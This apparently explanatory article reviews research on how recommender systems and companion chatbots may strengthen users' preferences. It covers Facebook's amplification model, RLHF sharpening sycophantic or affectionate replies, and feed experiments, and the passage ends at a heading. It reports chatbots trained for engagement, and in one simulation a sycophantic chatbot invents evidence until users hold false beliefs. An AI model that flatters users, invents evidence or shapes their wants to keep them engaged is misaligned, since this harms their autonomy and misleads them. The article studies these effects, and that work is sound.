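# Preference amplification: from recommender systems to companion chatbots

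## How a feedback loop can change what people want

A recommender system is software that chooses which existing items (posts, videos, songs) to show a person, based on past behaviour. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user. Both adjust to their users. Since the 2010s, researchers have asked whether users also change in response, coming to want more of whatever the system has learned to supply.

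A preference shift occurs when exposure to a system changes what a person wants. Preference amplification is a preference shift in which an existing leaning grows stronger because the system keeps responding to it. Most of the research concerns recommender systems, and how far it applies to companion chatbots depends partly on how each product works.

### A feed and a companion

Suppose a woman opens a video app, watches a clip about sourdough to the end, and swipes past a football clip after two seconds. The app logs what it showed her, what she played, for how long, and whether she tapped "like". Many recommenders then use collaborative filtering, which *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) describes as inferring one person's preferences from everybody's. If other people who finished the sourdough clip also finished one about croissants, the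 app will probably show her a croissant clip tomorrow.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) puts this into notation. At each step t, a person sees a list of items and picks one. Her preferences are represented by a list of numbers, u_t, and the item she picks by another, x_t. The value she gets from the item is the dot product of the two, u_tᵀx_t. The subscript on u matters most here because it allows her preferences to change from one step to the next.

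Suppose she also has a companion app, with a character she has named Theo. On Monday she types that she is dreading a review with her manager. On Thursday evening she gets a message from Theo asking how it went. A large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, composed the message rather than picking it from a stock of existing ones. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes three layers around the model: a definition of the character, a store of what the user said earlier, and cues that make the output read like a person's, such as typing indicators and programmed pauses. The company can log how many messages she sends, how long she stays, whether she returns the next day and which replies she rates. It also has her worries in her own words, which a watch history rarely contains.

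Two American states now define companion chatbots in law. California's Senate Bill 243 covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across many interactions. New York's law covers systems that retain information between sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exclude customer service bots.

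### How many people use AI for companionship

Estimates range from 4% to 33%, and much of the difference arises because the surveys asked different questions of different groups. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots. A chart from the same survey, the Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), puts use for emotional support or advice at 10% and for companionship at 4%.

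Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported a figure of 27% of US adult internet users. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only a fifth of that group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure.

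*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults in Britain that grouped together AI use for companionship, social interaction and emotional support. A third of respondents had used AI for one of these purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Young people report more use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion.

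Perhaps one adult in twenty therefore seems to use AI for companionship regularly, while a much larger group tries it now and then. Of the British adults who had sought company or support from AI, 68% used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and 5% used a product designed for companionship, so evidence about ordinary assistants matters here too.

### What "trained for engagement" means

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by days active, messages sent, time spent or reactions given. Retention is the share of users who come back after a stated period, such as a week. Companies compute both from user signals, which are actions that software can log and learn from, such as continuing a chat or giving a thumbs-up. A system is trained for engagement when its developers repeatedly and automatically adjust it to raise one of these numbers. This can make people want more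 bread videos, or more of Theo, without anyone at the company deciding that they should. Chai and Meta have both trained companion chatbots this way.

Chatbot developers often use a reward model, a model that predicts which reply people will prefer or react to. They train it on past choices or logged reactions, then use its predictions to score the chatbot's replies during training. This lets them train the chatbot on far more replies than any group of people could read.

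Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score may cover a single action or everything that follows over weeks. Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend in recommenders towards scoring over longer periods.

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference in use must come from the version. The test doesn't show how the version caused that difference.

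*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) offers a hint of what a score based on engagement would reward in conversation. The study covers people who used chatbots heavily, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. For each message, the researchers estimated how much longer the conversation would continue. On average, it continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot. Romance may not be the cause, since people who already intend to talk for a long time may be more likely to flirt. In either case, a reward model fitted to conversation length would tend to score romantic replies highly.

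### Four ways to get the same rise in use

Suppose a video app has 100 users. Fifty are keen bakers who watch 40 minutes a day, and fifty are casual users who watch 10, so the average is 25 minutes. Engineers change the recommender, and three months later the average is 30 minutes. At least four different sequences of events could have produced that increase.

| What happened | Keen users | Casual users | Average |
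|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50 people, 40 min | 50 people, 10 min | 25 min |
| The system learned a fixed taste better | 50 people, 50 min | 50 people, 10 min | 30 min |
| An existing taste grew stronger | 50 people, 50 min | 50 people, 10 min | 30 min |
| A new taste appeared | 50 people, 40 min | 50 people, 20 min | 30 min |
| People with other tastes left | 50 people, 40 min | 25 people, 10 min | 30 min |

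Viewing times alone can't show whether the system learned more about the bakers or their taste for bread grew, because both produce identical rows. If the system only learned, u_t has not changed, and the bakers would always have watched 50 minutes had the app found enough good clips. If their taste grew, months of bread clips have changed u_t, and the bakers used to want only 40 minutes even from a perfect feed. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could restore the old feed, or offer the bakers a mixed selection outside the app, and see whether they choose bread more often than they once did. The experiment would also need a comparison group, because tastes change on their own. Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing against how preferences would change if a recommender picked items at random, which roughly approximates having no recommender.

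Sinha and colleagues tried to estimate, without an experiment, which ratings reflect a recommendation and which reflect an intrinsic preference. They work backwards from a single snapshot of everybody's ratings, and the accuracy of their estimates depends on how well their stated assumptions hold.

When the casual users develop a new taste, such as an interest in furniture restoration, it counts as a preference shift because exposure caused it, but not as amplification, because they had no earlier leaning to strengthen.

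In the departure history, nobody's taste changes. Twenty-five casual users get bored with the bread videos and delete the app, and the average rises because they watched less than the users who stay. An analyst could detect this from the total, which falls from 2,500 minutes a day to 2,250, whereas in the other three histories it rises to 3,000. But if 25 newcomers who watch 30 minutes each arrive in the same months, the total also rises to 3,000.

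*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses the statistical terms "covariate shift" for a change in who the users are and "concept shift" for a change in what a given user is interested in. Its example of covariate shift is a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. This can register as better performance, so the recommender keeps making similar recommendations. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) point out that in traditional models the system's choices affect how well each recommendation does, but not how long the person stays.

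Departures can also make a well-run A/B test misleading. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models an app where new users arrive every period and each existing user leaves with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the quality of the user's recommendations and e is private reasons to stay that the system can't observe. The app serves one group well (q = 3/4) and another badly (q = 1/4). A new algorithm raises quality for the badly served group to 7/16 and lowers it slightly for the other, to 45/64. In a test run immediately after the change, Ma's formulas give a rise in average quality from 0.625 to about 0.637, and fewer people leave. Once arrivals and departures balance again, average quality is about 0.611 and the app has fewer users than it started with, even though no individual's preferences have changed. This happens because the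 small loss in quality fell on the larger group and its effect took longer to show.

The same four explanations apply to Theo. Suppose the companion app's average user goes from 25 messages a day to 30. The app may have learned that its users like questions about their day. Users may have come to want such questions more. Some may have started to want a goodnight exchange, which they had never thought of before. Or the people who found Theo cloying may have stopped using the app.

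*Living with AI Companions* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart with real data. Among 439 people who completed a follow-up survey, those who interacted more intensively with chatbots at the start also reported more social engagement with them later, and the study describes the dynamics as reinforcing. This finding would fit a taste that grows with use, but it would equally fit stable differences between people, since somebody with a strong and steady taste for chatbot company will report heavy use both times.

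### The three links of the loop

In this kind of feedback loop, the system adapts to a person's behaviour, exposure to what it offers changes the person, and their changed behaviour feeds the next adaptation. When the woman on the video app finishes a sourdough clip, the recommender shows her more bread. After some weeks, she cares more about bread than she did. She now finishes nearly every bread clip, so the recommender drops the last of the football clips.

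Amplification requires that the system adapts to the user, that her preferences change in response, and that her new behaviour feeds back into the system. If the system adapts but she stays the same, it only gets better at finding what she already liked. If she changes but the system doesn't adapt, it influences her much as a billboard would. If the system adapts and she changes, but her new behaviour never reaches the system, her preferences shift once and the change doesn't build. A complete loop can still settle down, for instance if each round changes her preferences less than the one before.

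Some terms used in public debate blur the distinction between these links. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) separates two of them, using "filter bubble" for the limited selection a recommender shows and "echo chamber" for the strengthening or weakening of a person's interest through repeated exposure. A narrow feed is evidence about the software, but finding out whether it has changed the viewer requires some measurement of the viewer.

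*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes much the same feedback loop for chatbots. The chatbot picks up preferences from ratings, settings and behaviour, the user adapts to the chatbot, and the chatbot then adapts to the changed user, so neither is the same at interaction 500 as at interaction 10. The paper proposes how this process works but does not measure the size of the effect. A user's changed behaviour can also affect a companion chatbot in two ways. It can enter the stored memory of that user's character, possibly within seconds, or it can be combined with other users' logs when the company next trains the model. Training on these combined logs can let one group's habits shape the replies that strangers get.

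Few studies cover the whole loop. Researchers can assume all three links in a mathematical model and work out what follows, while experiments on real people more often show one or two. For each case, from Facebook's mathematical model to the chatbot trials, the question is which links it demonstrates and which it assumes.

### Judging a system by wants it has changed

Giving people what they want, the usual defence of a recommender, works as a standard only if the recommender doesn't itself change what they want. Suppose the baker wanted 40 minutes of video in January and wants 50 in June because of the feed. The extra ten minutes are a success by her June preferences, but time lost from her evening by her January ones. The usage log can't show which preferences should count.

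Carroll and colleagues observe that standard engagement metrics ignore these changes. A system could completely change a person's preferences and still score well if the person stayed engaged. They also explain that training for long-term engagement might encourage these changes because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. More content may exist for them, or they may be strong preferences, which produce more use than mild ones. Not all changes are harmful. People pick up a love of baking from television and are glad of it, but a metric that penalised all change would count that against the programme.

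How much people use something is also a poor guide to how much they enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues draw on a distinction in psychology between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other. In a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the questionnaire. Only 11% of the teenagers who used it said they enjoyed it a lot. Many of them may treat it as a tool, like a search engine, and not expect to enjoy it much.

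## Facebook's model of preference amplification and its video experiment

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) expresses all three links of the loop as equations. Three of its four authors worked at Facebook. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a recommender and its user never settle into a stable state, and it reports an experiment on about 74,000 users of a Facebook video recommender. The proof assumes that exposure strengthens a taste, and the experiment did not measure tastes, so neither shows whether exposure changes what real people want.

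### How the model works

As in Carroll and colleagues' notation, one list of numbers, x, represents the video and another, u, represents the user. Here, though, u is the system's estimate of how much the user values each feature, such as genre, length or language, rather than her actual preferences. A video's features never change.

The score of a video is the dot product s = u·x. The system turns the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the video, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 0.5 gives 62%, and a score of 2 gives 88%.

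The system picks a video to show at random, with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the video's score. This rule is called softmax, and β sets how strongly it favours high scores. When β is close to zero, every video has nearly the same chance of appearing, and when β is very large, the top-scoring video almost always appears.

The user then likes the video (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), and the system corrects its estimate by gradient descent. The update is u_new = u + η(y − σ(s))x, where η is the learning rate. If she likes bread videos more often than the system predicted, u moves towards bread. If the predictions are right on average, u stays where it is on average.

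So far this is an ordinary recommender. The unusual part is the user, who likes a video with probability

π(x) = σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), where r(z) = K · z · e^(−z²).

The function r is the drift. The constant K is about 2.33 and keeps r between −1 and 1. The factor α keeps the final probability between 0 and 1, and equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones. The user's sensitivity, γ, is also between 0 and 1. A user with γ = 0 behaves exactly as the system predicts.

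Drift is zero for a video with a score of 0. It peaks at a score of about 0.7, where the system predicts a 67% chance of a like, and is almost zero again by a score of 3. Kalimeris and colleagues reason that people with firm opinions are unlikely to change them much. For negative scores, drift is the same size but in the opposite direction, so a video that a user mildly dislikes makes her dislike that kind of video more.

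This definition makes the user's taste depend on the system's estimate of it, with her taste always a little further in the same direction. As the system moves its estimate toward her taste, her taste moves further away, and this feedback produces the result.

### Why the estimate keeps growing

The proof is short. Put the user's formula into the update rule and average over everything the system might show. The drift r(u·x) is just u·x multiplied by a positive number, so the update becomes

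u_new = (I + M)u, where M = Σ c_x · x xᵀ and every c_x is positive.

The squared length of the new estimate is then |u|² + 2uᵀMu + |Mu|². The middle term equals 2Σ c_x(u·x)², which is positive as long as at least one video has a nonzero score. Kalimeris and colleagues guarantee this by requiring that the catalogue vary along every feature direction (that XXᵀ have full rank). So the length of u grows at every step, whatever the learning rate.

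A fixed point is an estimate at which the updates stop. The paper proves that there is exactly one, u = 0, and that it is unstable. At u = 0 the system estimates no preferences for the user and shows everything equally often, but even the smallest shift in the estimate, in any direction, starts to grow. A Facebook blog post about the work differs slightly in stating that no fixed point exists.

For example, suppose the catalogue has only bread clips (x = +1) and football clips (x = −1), with β = 1, γ = 0.5, η = 1 and a mild initial lean towards bread, u = 0.5. The system shows bread 73% of the time. It predicts that she will like a bread clip 62% of the time, but because of drift she likes it 79% of the time. She likes football clips 21% of the time, compared with a predicted 38%. Each error pushes u up by 0.17.

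| Step | u with the paper's drift | Bread clips shown | u with the drift reversed | Bread clips shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 73% | 0.50 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 79% | 0.33 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 84% | 0.18 | 59% |
| 10 | 1.48 | 95% | 0.00 | 50% |

The right-hand columns show the model with one sign reversed, so that exposure weakens a taste instead of strengthening it. This crudely represents habituation, in which something becomes less appealing with repeated exposure. Now u = 0 is stable, and the feed returns to an even mix. The theorem therefore depends on the direction of the drift, which Kalimeris and colleagues assume. They note that researchers have used similar functions to model political opinions, but they did not estimate this one from data on viewers.

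Even with the paper's drift, a taste that "always grows" can grow very slowly. In the example, u reaches 2 after about fifty steps, when 98% of the clips are bread, but it needs roughly 8,000 more steps to reach 3. A taste that followed these equations would appear to have levelled off.

The paper also states the stronger result that, if the features are uncorrelated, every individual score moves further from zero and keeps its sign. The printed proof works only when the catalogue has exactly as many items as features, because it treats XᵀX as an identity matrix. With more items than features, a score close to zero can move toward zero instead. This doesn't affect the result about the length of u.

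### What the simulations add

Simulations with a large catalogue show how quickly the feed narrows and for whom. Kalimeris and colleagues used 15 features and ran the simulations on synthetic catalogues of 100,000 items and on catalogues built from real ratings of 10,208 films and 982 songs. For the film and song catalogues, they took starting tastes from the 50 people who had rated the most items in each dataset. They used the drift function to simulate users' reactions in every case.

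The estimate grew in all of them. The predicted chance of a like rose towards 1 for items with positive scores and fell towards 0 for the rest. Eventually, nearly all the recommendations came from the 5% of items that best matched the user's starting profile.

A steeper recommender (higher β) narrowed the feed faster. It slowed the growth in the length of u in the synthetic catalogues but sped it up with the film and song data. More sensitive users (higher γ) changed faster on every measure. When the researchers replaced the averaged update with 30 random recommendations per step, u still grew, but the narrowing was weaker and varied widely between runs.

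In another test, 1% of the catalogue represented problematic content, roughly the estimated share on real platforms. The simulated users started with a leaning towards it. Their chance of seeing such an item kept rising with use, even when the researchers cut its share of the catalogue to 0.1%. The system first recommended ordinary items that resembled the user's starting taste, and the updates that followed led it to the rare items. On a real platform, those ordinary items might be borderline videos that lead to worse ones.

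Removing most of the problematic items therefore didn't solve the problem in the simulation. Lowering the learning rate over time helped more. The system reacted less to each new sign of interest, so the feed stayed more varied.

A user's profile can also change when their taste does not. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds of recommendations for 6,040 film raters. In each round, the simulated users accepted some of the recommended films, mostly those near the top of the list, and the system added those films to their profiles. The mix of genres in the profiles moved further from its starting point every round. The researchers point out that this is a change in the system's representation of users' taste, not in their intrinsic taste.

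### The experiment on Facebook video

The live experiment concerned videos that a classifier marked as probably containing borderline nudity. These videos broke no rules, but Facebook thought people might object to them after repeated exposure. Kalimeris and colleagues selected users for whom such videos averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. They put 37,000 in a treatment group and 37,000 in a control group. For the treatment group, the system multiplied the score of every borderline video by 0.1, which pushed it far down the ranking. The experiment ran for three weeks.

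Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at the start. The treatment group then saw progressively less than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant. The treatment group's overall interactions with videos, such as likes and comments, rose by as much as 2%, though the paper gives no margin of error for that figure.

This result was useful to a company worried that safer recommendations would reduce engagement. But the experiment measured only how people's behavior changed when they saw different videos, and several explanations fit the result. The system may have overrated these videos from the start, for example by treating idle watching as interest. People may have tired of them. They may also be reluctant to like or comment on a near-nude video where friends can see it, in which case almost any replacement would get more reactions. None of these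 explanations requires exposure to have strengthened people's taste for the videos. If it had, removing them might have lowered engagement, at least for a while.

The widening gap between the groups looks more like a feedback loop. When the system shows a user fewer borderline videos, she clicks on fewer of them, so the system lowers its estimate of her interest and shows her fewer still. But the estimate would fall even if her interest stayed the same. Measuring drift in users' interests would have required showing both groups an identical feed after the three weeks and comparing how often each chose borderline videos.

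### Models with other kinds of drift

Facebook's drift function is one guess among several. In its equations, the system's estimate of a person's taste changes that taste. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, doubt that this is the right causal relationship, because a person sees the recommendations and not the estimate. They propose basing models on effects that psychologists have already measured.

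One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In their version, a person's taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the system shows, whether they like it or not. In an experiment they cite, people rated the proportions of made-up products 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale with each additional viewing. The gain fell to 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

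In hedonic adaptation, by contrast, people's satisfaction returns to a baseline after a while. Listeners in another cited study liked a song 15 points less, out of 100, after a minute than after ten seconds. Viewers who saw a painting three times, for 15 seconds each, lost about 12 points of enjoyment. These exposures were very short, and enjoying one song is not the same as having a taste for a genre, but there is laboratory evidence for drift in both directions.

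The third effect, operant conditioning, makes taste depend on surprise. A video that is better than expected strengthens the taste for that kind of video. But after a run of good ones, expectations rise and the next video disappoints. In the simulations, tastes grew, gave way to boredom, and then grew again for another kind of video. Curmei and colleagues say they found no such swings in the psychological literature, so this version may be wrong.

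Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, stay closer to Facebook's idea. In their model, people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel. But the model fixes the length of the preference vector at 1, so tastes can change direction but can't grow indefinitely. Suppose a person's affinity for a video is 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, and each showing has a strength of 0.1. After ten showings, the affinity is 0.83. Dean and Morgenstern also mention evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations, an effect their model leaves out.

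Two of the Facebook researchers later changed this assumption. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) give each person an inherent taste that keeps pulling them back. At each step, the person's new taste is a mix of their inherent taste, their current taste and the item they just consumed. If a person always picks the same item, their taste still grows, but with the weights used in the experiments it stops at a mix of 23% inherent taste and 77% that item. More generally, they prove that a single resting point exists as long as the numbers describing the items are small enough.

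These models differ most clearly on content a person doesn't like. Suppose the baker mildly dislikes football, but her app keeps showing it to her.

| Model | What happens to her taste for football |
|---|---|
| Kalimeris and colleagues | She dislikes it more and more, at a slowing rate |
| Dean and Morgenstern | She dislikes it more, up to a fixed limit |
| Mere exposure (Curmei and colleagues) | She comes to like it |
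| Hedonic adaptation (Curmei and colleagues) | It returns to her baseline, whatever she watches |
| Chee and colleagues | If she watches it, she settles between her inherent taste and football |

An experiment that showed people videos they didn't want could rule some of these out. Curmei and colleagues' method includes tests against data from a live recommender, but they did not run them.

The choice of drift also changes how much the recommender matters. In the bread-and-football example, Facebook's drift raises u by 0.17 in the first step whatever the value of β, because seeing football strengthens her taste for bread just as much as seeing bread does. Under mere exposure, seeing football weakens that taste. If her taste moves a tenth of the way towards each clip and the system knows her taste exactly, then with β = 1 her lean falls from 0.5 to 0.496 in the first step, because the occasional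 football clips move her further than the frequent bread clips do. With β = 2 the system shows bread 88% of the time, and her lean rises to 0.526 in the first step and eventually settles near 0.96. Under mere exposure, a company can therefore turn amplification on or off by changing how strongly its system favours the best match.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, reached a similar conclusion with a recommender that learns as it goes and users whose tastes move towards what it shows. The more the system relied on its current best guess instead of experimenting, the more it could polarise preferences. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that users who notice the influence and cut their consumption can prevent or limit an unwanted shift in their preferences.

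Amplification up to some limit is therefore a fairly common prediction, but the prediction that it continues without limit depends on Facebook's particular drift function.

### Replacing the catalogue with written replies

All of these models have a fixed catalogue, whereas the language model behind Theo writes each message afresh.

The rule for choosing what to show survives this change almost intact. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study chatbots that developers have trained against a reward model. In the idealised case, the trained chatbot gives a reply with probability proportional to

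(probability of the reply before training) × e^(β × reward).

This is the softmax rule again, with the reward in place of the score. Facebook's recommender gives every item in the catalogue equal weight before applying the scores, while the chatbot starts with the probability of each response under the untuned model.

Suppose that, before this training, one reply in ten tells the user that Theo missed her, and that the reward model scores such replies one point higher than the rest. With β = 1, their share rises from 10% to 23%. With β = 3, it rises to 69%. Three rounds with β = 1 also reach 69% if each round starts from the previous round's model. The user's taste stays the same in this calculation, so an increasingly affectionate chatbot is not in itself evidence that its users want more affection.

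Shapira and colleagues also show that the shift approaches zero when the untuned model almost never produces a kind of reply, or almost always does. This kind of training can only change how likely the model is to write replies it could already have written. But a language model can write such a vast range of replies that this limits it much less than a stock of videos limits a recommender. They also analyse a simpler method, in which the chatbot drafts several replies to each message and sends the one with the highest reward, much as a recommender picks from a small catalogue.

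Other parts of Facebook's model don't apply to companion chatbots. A video has the same features whoever watches it, but the meaning of a chatbot's "how did it go?" depends on what the user said earlier. *The User-In-Context Framework* points out that users also learn which phrasings get the replies they want. This lets them steer a chatbot more directly than a viewer can steer a recommender. Facebook's equations also update a separate estimate for each person, whereas companion companies mostly train one model on everybody's behaviour.

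The assumption about drift carries over unchanged to chatbots and is still untested. Replacing a catalogue with a language model gives no reason to think that people grow fonder of what they see or tire of it.

### Would written replies amplify more?

If exposure does strengthen a taste, there is good reason to expect more amplification from a system that writes its own content, because a catalogue limits how far a taste can move. In the models of Curmei and colleagues, a person's taste always stays within the region bounded by where it started, the items in the catalogue and their exact opposites. Once someone's taste matches the most extreme bread video on the app, for example, it can't become more extreme. A chatbot doesn't have this limit because it writes new content. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) describes a way to remove the limit for pictures,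 by generating new ones from a person's likes and dislikes without asking for a prompt.

The way these systems compute scores may also favour extremes. With a dot product, a video that is twice as intense in a direction the user likes gets twice the score, even if it is much more intense than she would choose. A recommender can only go as far as the most intense item in its catalogue, but a system that writes its own replies could keep getting more intense unless its developers penalise it for differing too much from the untuned model, as they commonly do.

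Under Facebook's own drift function, however, a reply far more intense than the user's taste hardly moves her. If u again starts at 0.5, a reply with x = 1.4 scores 0.7, close to the peak of the drift curve, and moves u by 0.23. A reply with x = 6 scores 3 and moves u by about 0.0001. Under these equations, a chatbot that always chose the highest-scoring reply would change its users less than one that chose replies slightly more intense than their current taste.

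*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation that comes closest to directly comparing choosing content with writing it. A simulated user starts out undecided and voices an opinion in each round, and the chatbot answers with whatever evidence best supports that opinion. In one version the chatbot can invent evidence, while in the other it can only pick from true facts, much as a recommender picks from a catalogue. The user updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, but she doesn't know that the chatbot is designed to agree with her.

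When the chatbot invented freely in every round, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of something false within 100 rounds. Since no real evidence reached them, the opinion they happened to voice first decided the outcome. This happened less often when the chatbot could only state true facts, but it still happened, so selecting which facts to present was enough to drive the loop. The study concerns beliefs, which the truth can help correct, whereas a taste for Theo's company has no true answer to correct it.

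*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models how users' tastes and generated content change together. Users pick their favourites from a model's output, the next version trains on those picks, and the users' shared taste then moves towards the average of what the new version produces. When the training data consist only of users' picks, the system can get stuck producing a single kind of output. In one experiment with an image generator and simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in the output rose from about 10% to more than 95% over 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, the output shifted towards cats instead.

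Changing how quickly the simulated users' tastes adapted made little difference to this lock-in. Repeated selection seems to have caused most of it, as with Theo's affectionate replies. The loop can therefore narrow what a chatbot writes, and so what its users see, even when drift is weak.

Data from outside the loop had a much larger effect. When 90% of each round's training images came from an ordinary, evenly mixed collection, the output stayed close to even whichever preference the users began with. Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data always leads to a single stable outcome, but at the settings used in their experiments, the proof would guarantee this only if users' picks made up less than one part in ten billion of the training data. The experimental result, with users' picks at 10% of the data, is more informative for a company deciding how much to train on its users'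 reactions.

Habituation could still weaken the effect or reverse it. Theo has one voice and one set of habits, so she may tire of Theo sooner than she would of a video feed supplied by thousands of strangers. A four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots found habituation. A language model can vary what it writes to delay boredom, but a companion that changed too much would no longer be the character she came back to talk to.

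## What experiments on social media feeds found

The models in the last section assume that exposure changes people's tastes, but Facebook's borderline-video experiment did not measure tastes. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds and then surveyed them, which comes closer to testing this assumption. Nearly all of these experiments concern politics, because their designers wanted to know whether feeds polarise people.

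Exposure, attitudes and tastes can change separately. If the video app starts showing the baker clips that attack a proposed sugar tax, her exposure has changed. If she turns against the tax, her attitude has changed. Her taste changes only if she comes to want more clips about the tax, and she could easily become firmly opposed to it without wanting to hear about it again. Amplification requires a change in taste, but a change in attitude at least shows that a feed can affect the person watching it.

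### The main studies

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, with Meta's cooperation, replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Liu, Hu and colleagues built a working copy of YouTube and made its recommendations more one-sided for some viewers (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025).

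Three other teams studied X, formerly Twitter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down people's feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users to keep the algorithm on or off. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) left the feed unchanged and asked people to judge the tweets it had picked for them.

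| Study | Platform | Comparison | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed or the usual algorithm | Tens of thousands | 3 months |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube, 2021–2024 | One-sided or balanced recommendations | 8,883 in four experiments | About 23 minutes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | More or fewer hostile posts, or no change | 1,256 | 7 days |
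| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | Ten tweets from each kind of feed | 806 | One survey |

### What people saw, and for how long

Changing how feeds were ranked changed what people saw, often by a lot. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Facebook users got 53.7% of their content from politically like-minded sources with the algorithmic feed and 48.1% with a chronological one. The chronological feed contained about half as much uncivil content, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources.

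People also spent 21% less time on Facebook without the algorithm, according to *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a blog post whose author had expected a fall of 8%. The author suggests that use may have kept declining over the months, which shorter tests would miss.

On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists 27% more common. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. Milli and colleagues had users label the tweets themselves. The tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small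 effect and 0.5 a medium one.)

In a two-month experiment at Northwestern University (2026), researchers tested a feed algorithm that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters and promoted constructive posts. The algorithm showed people less toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

The Facebook figures on untrustworthy content are in dispute because Meta changed the Facebook algorithm during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, intended to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these changes altered the feed of the control group, which kept the algorithm. In a separate Facebook dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources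 fell by about 24% around that time.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes caused a 24% drop throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78. That would still be fewer than in the chronological feed, but the reduction would be only about half as large. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes covered only part of the experiment.

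Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about them. Because of the changes, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, so its results on attitudes may not hold for the algorithm Facebook normally runs.

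### What happened to their attitudes

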